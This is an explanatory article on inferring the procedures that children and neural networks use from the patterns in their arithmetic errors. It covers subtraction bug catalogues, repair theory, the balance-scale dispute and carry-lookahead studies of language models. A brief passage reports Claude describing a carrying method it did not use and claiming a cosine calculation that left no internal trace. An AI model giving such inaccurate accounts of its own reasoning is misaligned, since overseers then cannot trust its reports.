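# Diagnosing neural network algorithms from their systematic error patterns

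## What a wrong answer can reveal about a procedure

Diagnosing an algorithm from its errors means studying wrong answers to work out how a person or program solves a class of problems. An algorithm is a procedure with definite steps, such as the column method for subtraction. Psychologists have long studied children's arithmetic this way, and researchers now try it on neural networks. These programs learn a task from examples and store what they have learned as numbers, with no readable description of the method. Most of this research concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Much of it uses arithmetic, because each problem has one right answer and anyone can work through a suspected method by hand to see what answer it would produce.

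Suppose a child answers 542 − 389 with 247 and 702 − 348 with 446. The correct answers are 153 and 354. Both wrong answers result from subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. In 542 − 389, the child calculates 9 − 2 = 7 in the ones column, 8 − 4 = 4 in the tens and 5 − 3 = 2 in the hundreds. The same method gives the correct answer to 586 − 243, which is 343, because no column requires borrowing.

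That right answer is of little use for finding the habit. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list dozens of faulty subtraction procedures that they had observed in schoolchildren. Taking the smaller digit from the larger is one of them. Another is to borrow ten for the current column and then forget to reduce the next column by one. Set beside correct subtraction, the two faults give these answers:

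| Procedure | 586 − 243 | 542 − 389 | 702 − 348 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct borrowing | 343 | 153 | 354 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 343 | 247 | 446 |
| Borrowing without reducing the next column | 343 | 263 | 464 |

All three procedures give 343 for 586 − 243, so a child with either fault would get full marks on a page of such problems. Only one of the three procedures gives the answer 247.

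Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make the same point about language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, everything they have done fits both addition and an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Only a problem that includes a number of 57 or more, such as 68 + 57, can distinguish the two. Even then, an answer of 125 would be consistent with some other rule that differs from addition for larger numbers. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite test does not by itself establish that a model has acquired the general rule.

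Strictly speaking, the puzzle applies to wrong answers too, since infinitely many odd procedures turn 542 − 389 into 247. But right and wrong answers differ in how many plausible procedures produce them. Every sound method of subtraction gives 153, including counting up from 389 to 542, and some of these methods share no steps. Few methods that a child might use give 247, and even fewer also give 446.

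A wrong answer can still fit more than one faulty procedure, however. A child who writes 80 − 27 = 67 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, or may be copying down the lower digit only when the upper one is 0. Brown and VanLehn list both faults. The problem 81 − 38 would distinguish them, because the first fault gives 57 and the second gives the correct answer, 43. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) lists the answers that some two dozen faults give to 15300 − 9522, and 14222 appears more than once. The ambiguity can be worse in multiplication. *Tracing Systematic Errors to Personalize Recommendations in Single Digit Multiplication and Beyond* (Savi, Deonovic and colleagues, 2021) discusses a child who writes 9 × 9 = 18. The child may have added, worked out 81 and reversed its digits (Dutch speakers say 81 as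 "one-and-eighty"), recalled the answer to 2 × 9, or just made a slip.

### Bugs, slips, candidates and heuristics

A *procedural bug* is a stable fault in a procedure that produces predictable wrong answers whenever a problem requires the faulty step. A child who borrows without reducing the next column will consistently write 62 − 44 = 28 but will get 68 − 44 right, because it requires no borrowing. For Brown and VanLehn, saying that a child has a certain bug means predicting which problems on a test the child will get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. They accept a bug only if it generates the child's answers to the entire test.

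A *slip* is a one-off mistake in carrying out a procedure, and it may not recur on the same problem. A child who knows how to borrow may write 62 − 44 = 17 through inattention, then write 18 when given the problem again.

Both terms describe what the child does. A *candidate algorithm* is the investigator's guess at that procedure, correct or flawed, specified fully enough that the investigator can compute its answer to every item and compare it with the child's. One candidate is "add ten to the upper digit and leave the next column alone", which gives 124 for 408 − 384. "Gets muddled about borrowing" is not a candidate, because it predicts no digits. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) puts 101 documented misconceptions into this form, as programs that produce the wrong working and the wrong answer for any suitable problem. Its opening example is a student who adds fractions by adding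 the numerators and adding the denominators, so that 1/2 + 1/3 comes to 2/5.

A *heuristic ensemble* is a collection of many partial rules rather than a single procedure. Each rule covers some inputs and favours some answers, and the sum of their votes decides the output. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached this description by finding the individual units, or neurons, in language models that raise the score of the right answer. In its running example, 226 − 68, no neuron works out the answer, 158, by itself. One neuron responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and favours the answers in that range. Others respond to cruder facts, such as the first number being even.

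As a simplified example, suppose a model solves 226 − 68 by adding up scores from three rules. The first rule raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180. The second raises the score of answers ending in 8, because a number ending in 6 minus a number ending in 8 always ends in 8. The third raises the score of answers close to 155, because 225 − 70 is 155. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three rules. If the third rule's effect happens to be weak on this problem, the model can answer 168, even though no step of any procedure has gone wrong.

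### One flawed algorithm or many partial rules

Researchers can check whether a trained network's errors match those one flawed general algorithm would produce, or are scattered, as they would be if the network used many partial rules.

An algorithm can work on numbers of any tested length and still have a systematic flaw. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition algorithms directly into two small language models, in ten separate sessions. The resulting models added correctly at every length in a sealed test with 100 problems per length. Yet the reports from all ten sessions say that the algorithm can follow a carry through only a limited number of columns, and that it can fail on a run of five to eight columns in which each pair of digits sums to 9. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so five such columns in a row, starting from a given place, occur about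 once in 100,000 problems. Random problems would almost never expose the fault, but a tester who suspected it could easily construct a sum that does. A *discriminating item* is a problem of this kind, on which candidate algorithms give different answers or have different error rates.

If a network used an ensemble of heuristics, its errors would probably not track any single feature of the problem so cleanly. It would fail wherever the combined heuristics only weakly favored the right answer, so it might get 226 − 68 wrong but 227 − 68 right.

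A neural network can combine an approximate method with an exact one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. If only the estimate were wrong, the answer would presumably be 85 or 105, with the final 5 intact. But a child who forgot to carry the one would also write 85, so that error on this one sum would not show which method was used. Asking the model does not settle the question either, because when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

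### How a language model writes a sum

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, a single digit or a group of up to three digits, and how a model splits numbers into tokens can cause errors. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

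The model writes a number from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The problems 444 + 555 = 999 and 445 + 555 = 1,000 differ only in one final digit, but their answers have no digit in common. This is because a column that sums to 9 produces no carry on its own but, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, passes on any carry it receives. A run of these columns can therefore make the first digit of the answer depend on the last digits of the problem. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason why the usual way of writing sums suits language models badly, since the model must write the leading digit before any of the digits it may depend on.

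A model that answers straight away has to work out those carries internally, during the single pass that produces the first token. It can instead write out its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) divides models' written reasoning on 101 addition problems into 5,598 fragments. In 405 of them the model records a digit and any new carry ("Write down 0, carry over 1"), and in 195 it adds in a carry from an earlier column ("5 + 1 (carry) = 6"). Such working can proceed from right to left, and a mistake may be visible in one of the written lines. However, the written steps don't always match what the model computed. Anthropic also caught Claude claiming to have calculated the cosine of a large number, when the researchers found no trace of that calculation inside the model.

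A model's answers also depend on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, the model will give essentially the same answer each time it sees the same problem. Often the software instead draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a model that puts 80% of its probability on 153 will get 542 − 389 wrong about one time in five.

### Which items, how often, and which answer

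People tend to call an error "systematic" or "random" without distinguishing three questions: which items it occurs on, whether it recurs when the same item is repeated, and which wrong answer appears.

Which problems are answered wrongly is a useful but limited clue. Both faulty procedures in the table above fail on the same two problems and solve the third, so a record of only whether each answer was right or wrong could not distinguish them. Slips can also make errors look systematic, because longer problems offer more chances to slip.

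Recurrence separates bugs from slips in a child, whose attention varies from day to day, but it is weaker evidence of a bug in a network. When the software always takes the most probable token, every error recurs, even if an ensemble of heuristics made the wrong answer only slightly more probable than the right one for a single pair of numbers. Sampling from the network's token probabilities makes the test more informative, because a bug should produce the same wrong answer nearly every time and a near-tie should not.

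The most informative part of an error is usually the wrong answer itself. In column addition, the digit to write down is the last digit of the column's sum plus the incoming carry. In 247 + 385 = 632, the tens column gives 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so the digit is 3. A model that answers 622 has a tens digit exactly one too low, as if it had left out the carry. A digit one too high would suggest that the model added a carry where there was none. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses this arithmetic to infer which carry a model acted on. When the model made a carry error, its internal state lay close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits. The internal states for other errors were scattered much more widely.

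The three questions can have different answers for the same error. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors occurred at a *close carry*, a column whose sum is 9 or 10, so that a small misjudgement creates or loses a carry. The first wrong digit was one too high beside a 9 or one too low beside a 10. The place and the digit both suggest a fault in carrying. But for several of the models, each close carry seemed to go wrong much like the toss of a biased coin, independently of the other close carries, as slips would. Bie and colleagues tested that independence between columns across different sums, so their result doesn't show that the same sum, asked twice, would fail in a different place.

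## How psychologists diagnosed bugs in children's subtraction

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed BUGGY, a computer program that diagnosed children's subtraction errors. It applied one faulty procedure after another to the problems on a child's test and looked for the procedure that gave the child's answers. Burton's later version, DEBUGGY, analysed the tests of several thousand children.

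Brown and colleagues describe a boy whose teacher had thought for much of a school year that his mistakes were random. He answered 923 + 481 with 114. Whenever the digits in a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. He did the same in multiplication. For 68 × 46, he worked out 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote 4, then 6 × 4 = 24 and wrote 2. He also answered 3,191 to a word problem that called for 2,975 + 1,828. The teacher saw only the answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well.

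One fault could cause errors in three kinds of work because all three use the same step. Brown and Burton therefore broke each skill into subprocedures that several skills can share. For subtraction, these include going through the columns from right to left, deciding whether a column needs borrowing, finding the digit to borrow from, changing a 0 to 9, and looking up a difference such as 13 − 7. Each subprocedure is a small program, and links show which subprocedures call which others. Brown and Burton called this structure a procedural network. By default, the network subtracts correctly, but it also contains faulty versions of the subprocedures, on average two or three for each correct one. A bug here is a faulty version that replaces the correct one.

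To diagnose a child, the program switches in one faulty version, works every problem on the test and stores the answers. It repeats this for each bug, then compares the stored answers with the child's, digit by digit. The child's correct answers also help, because they can rule out a bug that would have produced wrong ones. One common bug is to skip a 0 when borrowing and reduce the next digit to the left, without changing the 0 to 9. In *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1983) works out that this bug gives 98 for 305 − 117, but the correct answer, 198, for 315 − 117.

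Brown and Burton's 1978 paper, *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, reports a trial of the system on about 1,300 schoolchildren and 20,000 test items.

### Combined bugs, slips and the choice of problems

Many children have more than one bug. VanLehn describes a child who answered 7,002 − 239 with 4,873, as the skipped-zero bug predicts, but also answered 34 − 14 with 24. Another bug explains the second answer. When the two digits in a column are equal, the child writes that digit instead of 0.

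The program has to run such bugs together, because one can change or hide the effects of another. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger never borrows, so a fault in that child's borrowing would not show up in the answers. The 103 bugs that VanLehn's group had catalogued by the end of its main study make 5,253 pairs and 176,851 triples. *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) explains that DEBUGGY avoided trying them all by using particular kinds of error to suggest particular bugs, and that it then gathered evidence for each competing diagnosis.

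Slips also make bugs harder to diagnose. If a child follows a bug consistently but once writes 7 − 5 = 3 by mistake, no bug will reproduce all of the child's answers. DEBUGGY had a model of slips that allowed it to accept a diagnosis despite a few stray errors. But the more errors a program can attribute to slips, the more diagnoses will fit the same answers.

A good choice of problems reduces the ambiguity. Brown and Burton also made BUGGY into a game, in which teachers had to find a bug by setting problems for an imaginary pupil. One team, shown the answer 17 + 5 = 13, tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They decided that whenever a column's total was more than 9, the pupil wrote down the sum of that total's two digits. This theory gives 15 and 23 for the team's two problems, but so does adding up all the digits in each problem. The program then had the team predict the pupil's answer to 21 + 39.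 Their theory gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15, the sum of all the digits. The team had set problems much like the first example, and none of them distinguished the two procedures.

A test designer can avoid this mistake by running every bug on a proposed test and checking whether any of them give the same answers on every problem. For example, some children always borrow from the leftmost column. They get every two-column problem right, because the leftmost column is the correct one to borrow from, but they answer 365 − 109 with 166 instead of 256. A test for this bug therefore needs problems with at least three columns. One of VanLehn's test forms has 20 problems and includes 10,012 − 214 and 8,001 − 43, which require borrowing across several zeros.

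VanLehn reports DEBUGGY's results for 1,013 children at all stages of learning subtraction, and for a smaller study in which 67 third graders took two similar tests on consecutive days:

| DEBUGGY's diagnosis | 1,013 children, one test each | 134 papers from 67 children |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 98 | 14 |
| Slips only | 198 | 41 |
| One or more bugs | 340 | 35 |
| No diagnosis | 377 | 44 |

DEBUGGY identified a bug in about a third of the children in the main study and failed to diagnose 37%. It diagnosed fewer than half of the children who made errors other than slips.

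Some of the diagnoses are more convincing than others. Across both studies, DEBUGGY found bugs on 375 papers. On 103 of them, the only bug was taking the smaller digit from the larger, and so many matching papers are unlikely to be a coincidence. But DEBUGGY needed 134 different sets of bugs to explain the 375 papers, and 99 of these sets occurred only once. Because the program can choose among thousands of combinations, a set that fits only one child's 20 answers is much weaker evidence, at least until it has predicted that child's answers to new problems.

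### Deriving the bugs from impasses and repairs

A catalogue of bugs does not explain why children have those bugs and not others. Brown and VanLehn, in *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, called their own catalogue an "ad hoc" theory, because they had deliberately described the bugs in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find. Their alternative, repair theory, starts with a child who has forgotten or not yet learned a step of the procedure. On some problems this gap leads to an impasse, where the child cannot carry out the next step. A computer program would stop there, but the child improvises a simple way round the obstacle, called a repair, and carries on.

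Brown and VanLehn made this precise enough to run on a computer. They wrote correct subtraction as a set of rules, deleted one rule at a time, and ran the program until it got stuck. They then applied each repair from a short list. Suppose the rule for when to borrow is deleted and the problem is 548 − 163. The ones column gives 5, but in the tens column the child has to take 6 from 4.

| Repair | Answer to 548 − 163 |
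|---|---|
| Skip the column | 4, a blank, 5 |
| Give up on the problem | 5 |
| Swap the two digits | 425 |
| Count down from 4 until nothing is left | 405 |

The third repair gives the familiar smaller-from-larger bug. All four of these bugs turned up among schoolchildren.

Deleting a different rule produces a different impasse. A child who never learned to borrow across a zero gets stuck on 404 − 187 when the procedure requires reducing the 0 by one. A child who leaves the 0 alone and continues gets 227. A child who moves left and reduces the 4 instead gets 127.

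Brown and VanLehn insisted that any repair may follow any impasse, so adding a repair to explain one bug could make the theory predict others that nobody had seen. Some children, for example, answer 7,654 − 31 with 4,323 because they keep subtracting the 3 after the bottom number runs out of digits. Deriving this bug requires a repair in which the child looks to the right for a missing digit. But the theory would then also predict that some children who are stuck at a 0 reduce the digit to its right, which nobody had observed.

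To exclude such cases, the theory includes checks that Brown and VanLehn call critics, such as "don't leave a blank in the middle of the answer". A child may have picked these up from watching worked examples. Brown and VanLehn also wanted to rule out procedures that experts considered too absurd for any child to follow. One such procedure borrows correctly when the next digit is 0 but fails at ordinary borrowing. They blocked it with the principle that a child cannot keep the rule for a special case after losing the ordinary rule. The critics were less precise. The one against blanks removed an absurd procedure, but also the first bug in the table above, which children really had.

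The theory generated 33 procedures. One was correct subtraction, 21 were observed bugs, 10 were plausible bugs the group had not observed, and one was absurd. The group's catalogue then contained 89 bugs, so the theory accounted for less than a quarter of them. Brown and VanLehn found they could roughly double this coverage by allowing an impasse whenever a column met one of nine extra conditions, such as having a 0 on top. They left these conditions out of the theory because they had chosen them to fit the data.

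In a 1983 report, VanLehn replaced the deleted rules with a program, Sierra, that learned subtraction from simplified textbook lessons. Sierra suggested why some children borrow from the leftmost column. The textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems only, where "the next column to the left" and "the leftmost column" are the same column. A child who learns to borrow from "the leftmost column" will make no mistakes until the problems have three or more columns.

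Sierra generated 49 bugs. These included 25 of the 76 that DEBUGGY had found in the children's papers, leaving two-thirds unaccounted for. Seven of the others were absurd. Sierra's most impressive result was that it predicted bugs that experts had overlooked. Three analysts had searched the papers and believed that few bugs remained to be found. VanLehn then added 44 bugs to DEBUGGY's catalogue so that it could describe what Sierra was doing, and ran DEBUGGY on the papers again. It found six of the new bugs, two of them in seven cases each.

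### Children who switch between bugs

Repair theory also changed the idea of what stays the same in a child's systematic errors, from the bug to the impasse. A child who has a gap in a procedure and no settled way of dealing with it should keep reaching the same impasse but may repair it in different ways. The child will then appear to switch from one bug to another, which Brown and VanLehn called bug migration.

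*Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reproduces one such child's test. The child seems to have learned that borrowing means reducing a digit that is both next to the current column and at the far left. A three-column problem may have no such digit. On 365 − 109, a child with this rule could reduce no digit and answer 266, reduce the leftmost digit and answer 166, or reduce the neighbouring digit and answer 256, which is correct. On the test, the child reduced no digit in three problems, the neighbouring digit in two, and then the leftmost digit in seven. DEBUGGY could recognise only bugs that lasted for the whole test, so it presumably could not have diagnosed this child.

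The theory permits a child to switch only between repairs to the same impasse. It would explain very little if it allowed switching between any two bugs. Under the theory, a child who answers 404 − 187 with 227 on Monday may answer it with 127 on Wednesday, but should not switch to 317, which results from changing the 0 to 9 and then failing to reduce the 4. That bug involves no impasse, because the child leaves out a step without noticing.

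VanLehn presents bug migration as a prediction made before there was any evidence for it. This is less clear from the 1980 paper, in which Brown and VanLehn mention anecdotal cases and recall their "shock and disbelief" at the first data suggesting that bugs were unstable. The more specific claim about which bugs replace which is a better test of the theory.

The two-day study shows roughly how common switching was. Of the 67 children, 35 made no errors or only slips. Only three made errors that the same bugs, together with slips, could explain on both days. Another 12 met the same impasses on both days but repaired them differently, often while keeping other bugs unchanged. Thirteen more met an impasse on only one day, which VanLehn counts as unexplained, although he found stable bugs among these children too. The errors of the last four could not be analyzed.

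VanLehn reports that some bugs last much longer, and that a few children had the same bug when tested six months apart. This is hard to explain if children choose a repair afresh at each impasse. In 1987, VanLehn proposed that a child can learn from a repair in the same way as from a teacher's worked example. A child who repeatedly gets unstuck by borrowing from the leftmost column may come to treat this as the rule. He described the proposal as largely speculative and had not yet built it into a working model.

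### The undiagnosed and the poorly matched

Other researchers found the same limits. Orey and Burton reported in 1992 that about half of the children they analysed went undiagnosed. In algebra, *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra* found that many bugs were unstable and that the stable ones tended to be rare. In a 1993 paper on the stability of children's mathematics, Hennessy asked when a bug is "really a bug".

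Catalogues of faulty rules also worked poorly on new groups of pupils. The catalogue in the Leeds Modelling System, a program that diagnosed algebra errors, covered most of the difficulties of 15-year-olds but did much worse when researchers tried it on 24 pupils a year younger. Payne and Squibb (1990), in *Algebra Mal-Rules and Cognitive Accounts of Error*, likewise found that faulty rules identified in one sample of pupils were a poor guide to the errors in another. A catalogue meant to cover the mistakes that learners tend to make may therefore mostly contain the mistakes of the pupils who supplied it, with their particular textbooks and teachers.

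VanLehn answered the first objection by arguing that most of the undiagnosed children had made too many slips for a short test to reveal any underlying bug, and that some were switching between bugs. When he went through the 134 papers from the two-day study by hand, comparing the answers each child gave to nearly identical problems, the number he could not analyse fell from 44 to 11. He classed 14 papers as cases of switching between bugs within a test and attributed many more errors to slips.

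This shows that undiagnosed errors are not necessarily random. But a theorist who can call an error a bug, a slip or a change of repair has a lot of freedom in explaining it. VanLehn knew this, and he kept DEBUGGY's diagnoses as his official definition of a bug because his own could be biased by his "hope" of finding the bugs his theory predicted.

Because catalogues of bugs have limits, Langley and colleagues did without one. Their program, ACM, has seven elementary actions, such as adding ten to a digit, reducing a digit by one and moving to the next column. It searches for a sequence of these actions that produces the child's answer. For 93 − 25 = 72, it found only one sequence of five steps or fewer: take the difference of 3 and 5, move left, and take the difference of 9 and 2. After doing this for several problems, the program works out the conditions under which the child seems to use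 each action, so it can describe a bug that nobody has seen before. However, several sequences may lead to the same answer, and ACM also has trouble with a child who switches methods halfway through a test.

Another option is a less detailed diagnosis. The algebra study that found so many unstable bugs compared them with the results of rule-space analysis, which classifies pupils by the component skills they seem to have or lack. These classifications were more stable. Repair theory would predict this, because a gap in a child's knowledge can persist while the child's ways of coping with it vary. However, knowing which skill is missing is not enough to predict which digits the child will write.

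### The balance-scale dispute

Psychologists soon applied this kind of diagnosis to neural networks, in a dispute about a toy-balance task from Siegler's *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976). The balance is a beam with evenly spaced pegs on either side of its centre. The experimenter puts some weights on one peg on each side, and the child predicts which side will go down or whether the beam will balance. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products, known as torques. With three weights on the second peg to the left and two on the fourth peg to the right, the torques are 6 and 8, so the right side goes down.

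Siegler proposed that children move through four rules. Under Rule I they look only at the number of weights. Under Rule II they also consider distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III they always consider both, and they guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. Rule IV is to compare torques. An answer here can be only "left", "right" or "balance", so a single mistake reveals far less than a wrong number in subtraction. Siegler relied instead on the pattern of success across several types of problem:

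| Type of problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, unequal distances | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Weight and distance conflict, heavier side falls | Right | Right | Guess | Right |
| Weight and distance conflict, farther side falls | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |
| Weight and distance conflict, beam balances | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |

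Surprisingly, a child who advances from Rule II to Rule III should get worse at the problems in the second row, because the child now guesses instead of using a crude rule that happened to work. In his rule assessment method, Siegler assigned a child to a rule if enough of the child's answers matched it, such as 20 out of 24.

McClelland (1989), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, trained a small neural network on the same task without building in any of Siegler's rules. The network received weights and distances as separate inputs and adjusted its connection strengths after each error. Its training included extra problems with equal distances, so weight was the more useful cue early on. When McClelland scored its answers by Siegler's method, the network went through phases that matched Rules I, II and III, though it never settled into Rule IV. Since a network without explicit rules could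 produce answers that matched Rule II, a child's matching answers were not good evidence that the child had such a rule.

Varying the difference in torque between the two sides offered a way to distinguish strict rule-following from the networks' behaviour. A child who strictly follows Rule I says "balance" whenever the weights are equal, whether the distances are 3 and 2 or 4 and 1. A network that uses both weight and distance is more likely to predict a tilt in the second case, where the difference is larger. Ferretti and Butterfield had reported in 1986 that the size of the torque difference could affect which rule Siegler's method assigned to a child. This favoured the networks over a strict reading of the rules. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, reproduced the effect with a network that adds units as it learns, and reported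 that their networks reached the last of Siegler's stages.

Critics then questioned Siegler's scoring method. It compares answers only with rules the investigator has thought of and tolerates some mismatches, so it can assign a rule to someone who is doing something else. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, used latent class analysis, which does not start with a list of rules. It sorts people into groups whose members have the same probability of giving any particular answer to a given problem. The investigator then checks whether any group's answers look like a rule. In the children's data, several groups corresponded to Siegler's rules.

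Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking Stages of Cognitive Development*, applied the technique to networks of the kind Shultz had used. They concluded that the networks had not acquired the torque rule and that some of them followed patterns not found in children. A network can appear to use torque when it only adds weight and distance on each side, because the two rules often give the same answer. With three weights on the second peg of one side and two on the fourth peg of the other, the torques are 6 and 8 and the sums are 5 and 6, so addition also gives the right answer. Five weights on the first peg against two on the third can distinguish the rules, because the torques are 5 and 6 but the sums are 6 and 5.

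Shultz and Takane replied in the same year, in *Rule Following and Rule Use in the Balance-Scale Task*. They argued that latent class analysis tends to produce small, unreliable groups, and that some of the networks' supposedly unchildlike rules came from such groups. They also objected that focusing only on rules leaves out findings that rules do not explain, such as the effect of the torque difference. They conjectured that a simple extension of the network could learn the torque rule.

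## Turning a suspected algorithm into predicted errors

DEBUGGY's basic method, comparing a candidate algorithm's answers with a child's, also works for a neural network. Because a network can answer thousands of problems, while a child may tire after 20 subtractions, the investigator can test the network on many problems of exactly the kind for which two candidate algorithms give different answers.

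Some candidate algorithms include a guess, so the investigator calculates the probability of each possible answer. For example, a candidate that guesses whether to carry into the hundreds column in 147 + 255 might give 402 half the time and 302 the other half. A single answer of 402 or 302 cannot refute it, but the answers to a hundred similar problems can, because about 50 of them should be wrong if the candidate is correct.

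The investigator then runs the candidate algorithm and its rivals on a large pool of problems and keeps the problems on which their predictions differ. The rivals should include mundane ones, such as correct addition with occasional random slips.

The last step is to compare the candidates on problems that weren't used to come up with any of them. The better candidate gives higher probabilities to the answers the network actually wrote. A single digit can rule out a whole family of candidates. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli describe a language model that answered 9,627,541,239 + 2,928,938,366 with 12,556,479,065. The correct answer ends in 605, not 065. In the hundreds column, 2 + 3 gives 5, or 6 with a carry. The model wrote 0, which a wrong carry can't produce, so a candidate that makes mistakes only in its carries cannot explain this answer.

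### The one-digit lookahead hypothesis

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) applied this approach to addition in *The Lookahead Limitation*. They proposed that a language model, which has to write the leading digit first, estimates the carry from only the next column to the right.

They wrote the rule as a formula. Let *t* be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, and let *m* be the largest carry that could arrive in that column from further right. If the problem adds *k* numbers, a column of nines comes to 9*k*, so *m* = ⌊9*k*/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The model's guess at the carry is then one of two values:

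⌊*t*/10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + *m*)/10⌋

The rule calculates the first value assuming that no carry arrives from further right, and the second assuming that the largest possible carry does. If the two values differ, it picks one at random with equal probability. It then adds the result to the digits in the current column and outputs the last digit of the total.

With two numbers, *m* is 1, so the rule picks the carry at random only when the next column sums to exactly 9. In 147 + 293, the tens column sums to 13. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the rule carries 1 and writes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the correct first digit of 440. In 147 + 255, the tens column sums to 9. Since 9/10 rounds down to 0 but 10/10 is 1, the rule carries 0 or 1 with equal probability and writes 3 or 4 as the first digit. The correct answer is 402.

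Baeumel and colleagues arrived at this hypothesis by probing three small open models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's internal state. The researchers trained probes on 4,500 sums and tested them on another 500, trying to read each digit of a three-digit answer just before the model wrote the first digit. Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time. In these models, the probes read the first digit accurately and the second noticeably better than the third, which they got right less than 24% of the time (guessing would give about 10%). Llama writes a three-digit number as a single token, so it needs all three digits at once, and the probes could read all three.

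The low score for the last digit suggests that Mistral and Gemma ignore the ones column, but doesn't show it. The ones column affects the first digit only through whether it produces a carry. A network could represent that carry without representing the ones digit of the answer, and the probes might miss it because they were trained to find digits.

### Five carry conditions

Baeumel and colleagues then made five new sets of 100 sums, covering every way a carry can reach or fail to reach the hundreds column. The table shows how often the two models that write one digit at a time got the first digit right.

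| Tens column | Example | Hypothesis | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums to less than 9, no carry arrives | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sums to less than 9, a carry arrives | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Sums to more than 9 | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Sums to 9, a carry arrives | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Sums to 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

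The hypothesis correctly predicts where the errors occur. Almost all of them are in the last two rows, where the tens column sums to 9. Random errors would have been spread more evenly over the five sets.

However, the hypothesis predicts the wrong error rate. Both models did much better than a coin flip on the last two sets. A fair coin would match or beat even the lowest score, 71 out of 100, only about once in 60,000 tries.

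A tendency to carry cannot explain Gemma-2-9B's results if the model uses only the tens column. Baeumel and colleagues tested this model in the November 2025 version of their paper, which replaced Gemma-7B with two newer models. When the tens column summed to 9, Gemma-2-9B got 94% of first digits right if the units column produced a carry and 80% if it didn't. They suggest that the model tends to carry in uncertain cases. But a model that uses only the tens column would treat both kinds of sum alike. If it carries in 94% of the cases where carrying is right, it should also carry in about 94% of the cases where carrying is wrong, and so get only about 6% of those right instead of the observed 80%.

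A model that ignores the ones column should have two scores that add up to about 100%, whatever its bias. The actual totals were 148% for Mistral-7B, 167% for Gemma-7B, 174% for Gemma-2-9B and 143% for Gemma-2-2B. Unless the two sets of problems differed in some other important way, all four models were using some information from the ones column.

The models' wrong answers also differ from those the rule predicts. On 246 + 155, a model that follows the rule and wrongly predicts no carry into the hundreds would write 3. In the tens column, it would then account for the carry from 6 + 5 and write 0, followed by 1. The predicted wrong answer is therefore 301, but the models tended to write 391. On 256 + 142, a wrong first digit should lead to 498, but they tended to write 400. Baeumel and colleagues explain that after a wrong first digit, the models choose later digits that bring the number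 closer to the correct sum. If so, the rule describes at most how the models choose the first digit, and some other process that uses the approximate sum affects the rest.

Baeumel and colleagues also intervened on neurons in Gemma-2-9B that they had previously linked to the tens digit. While the model processed a sum without a carry, such as 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity on a sum whose tens column carries, such as 347 + 482 = 829. Over 200 such pairs, the probability of the original first digit (5 in this example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next digit up (6) rose by 48.8. This is good evidence that the tens column influences the first digit through these neurons. The experiment does not test the more controversial part of the hypothesis, that columns to the right of the tens have no influence.

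Llama got at least 99% of first digits right in all five sets, as expected of a model that writes the whole answer in one token. To test the hypothesis on Llama, Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, a carry from the tens must pass through a hundreds column that sums to 9 to reach the last digit of the first token. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply. Llama-3-70B got it right 48% of the time, compared with 79% on sums without carries. However, Llama-3-70B also got 21% to 30% of the digits in each position wrong on sums without carries, and the hypothesis does not explain those errors.

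### Recalculating the predicted accuracy

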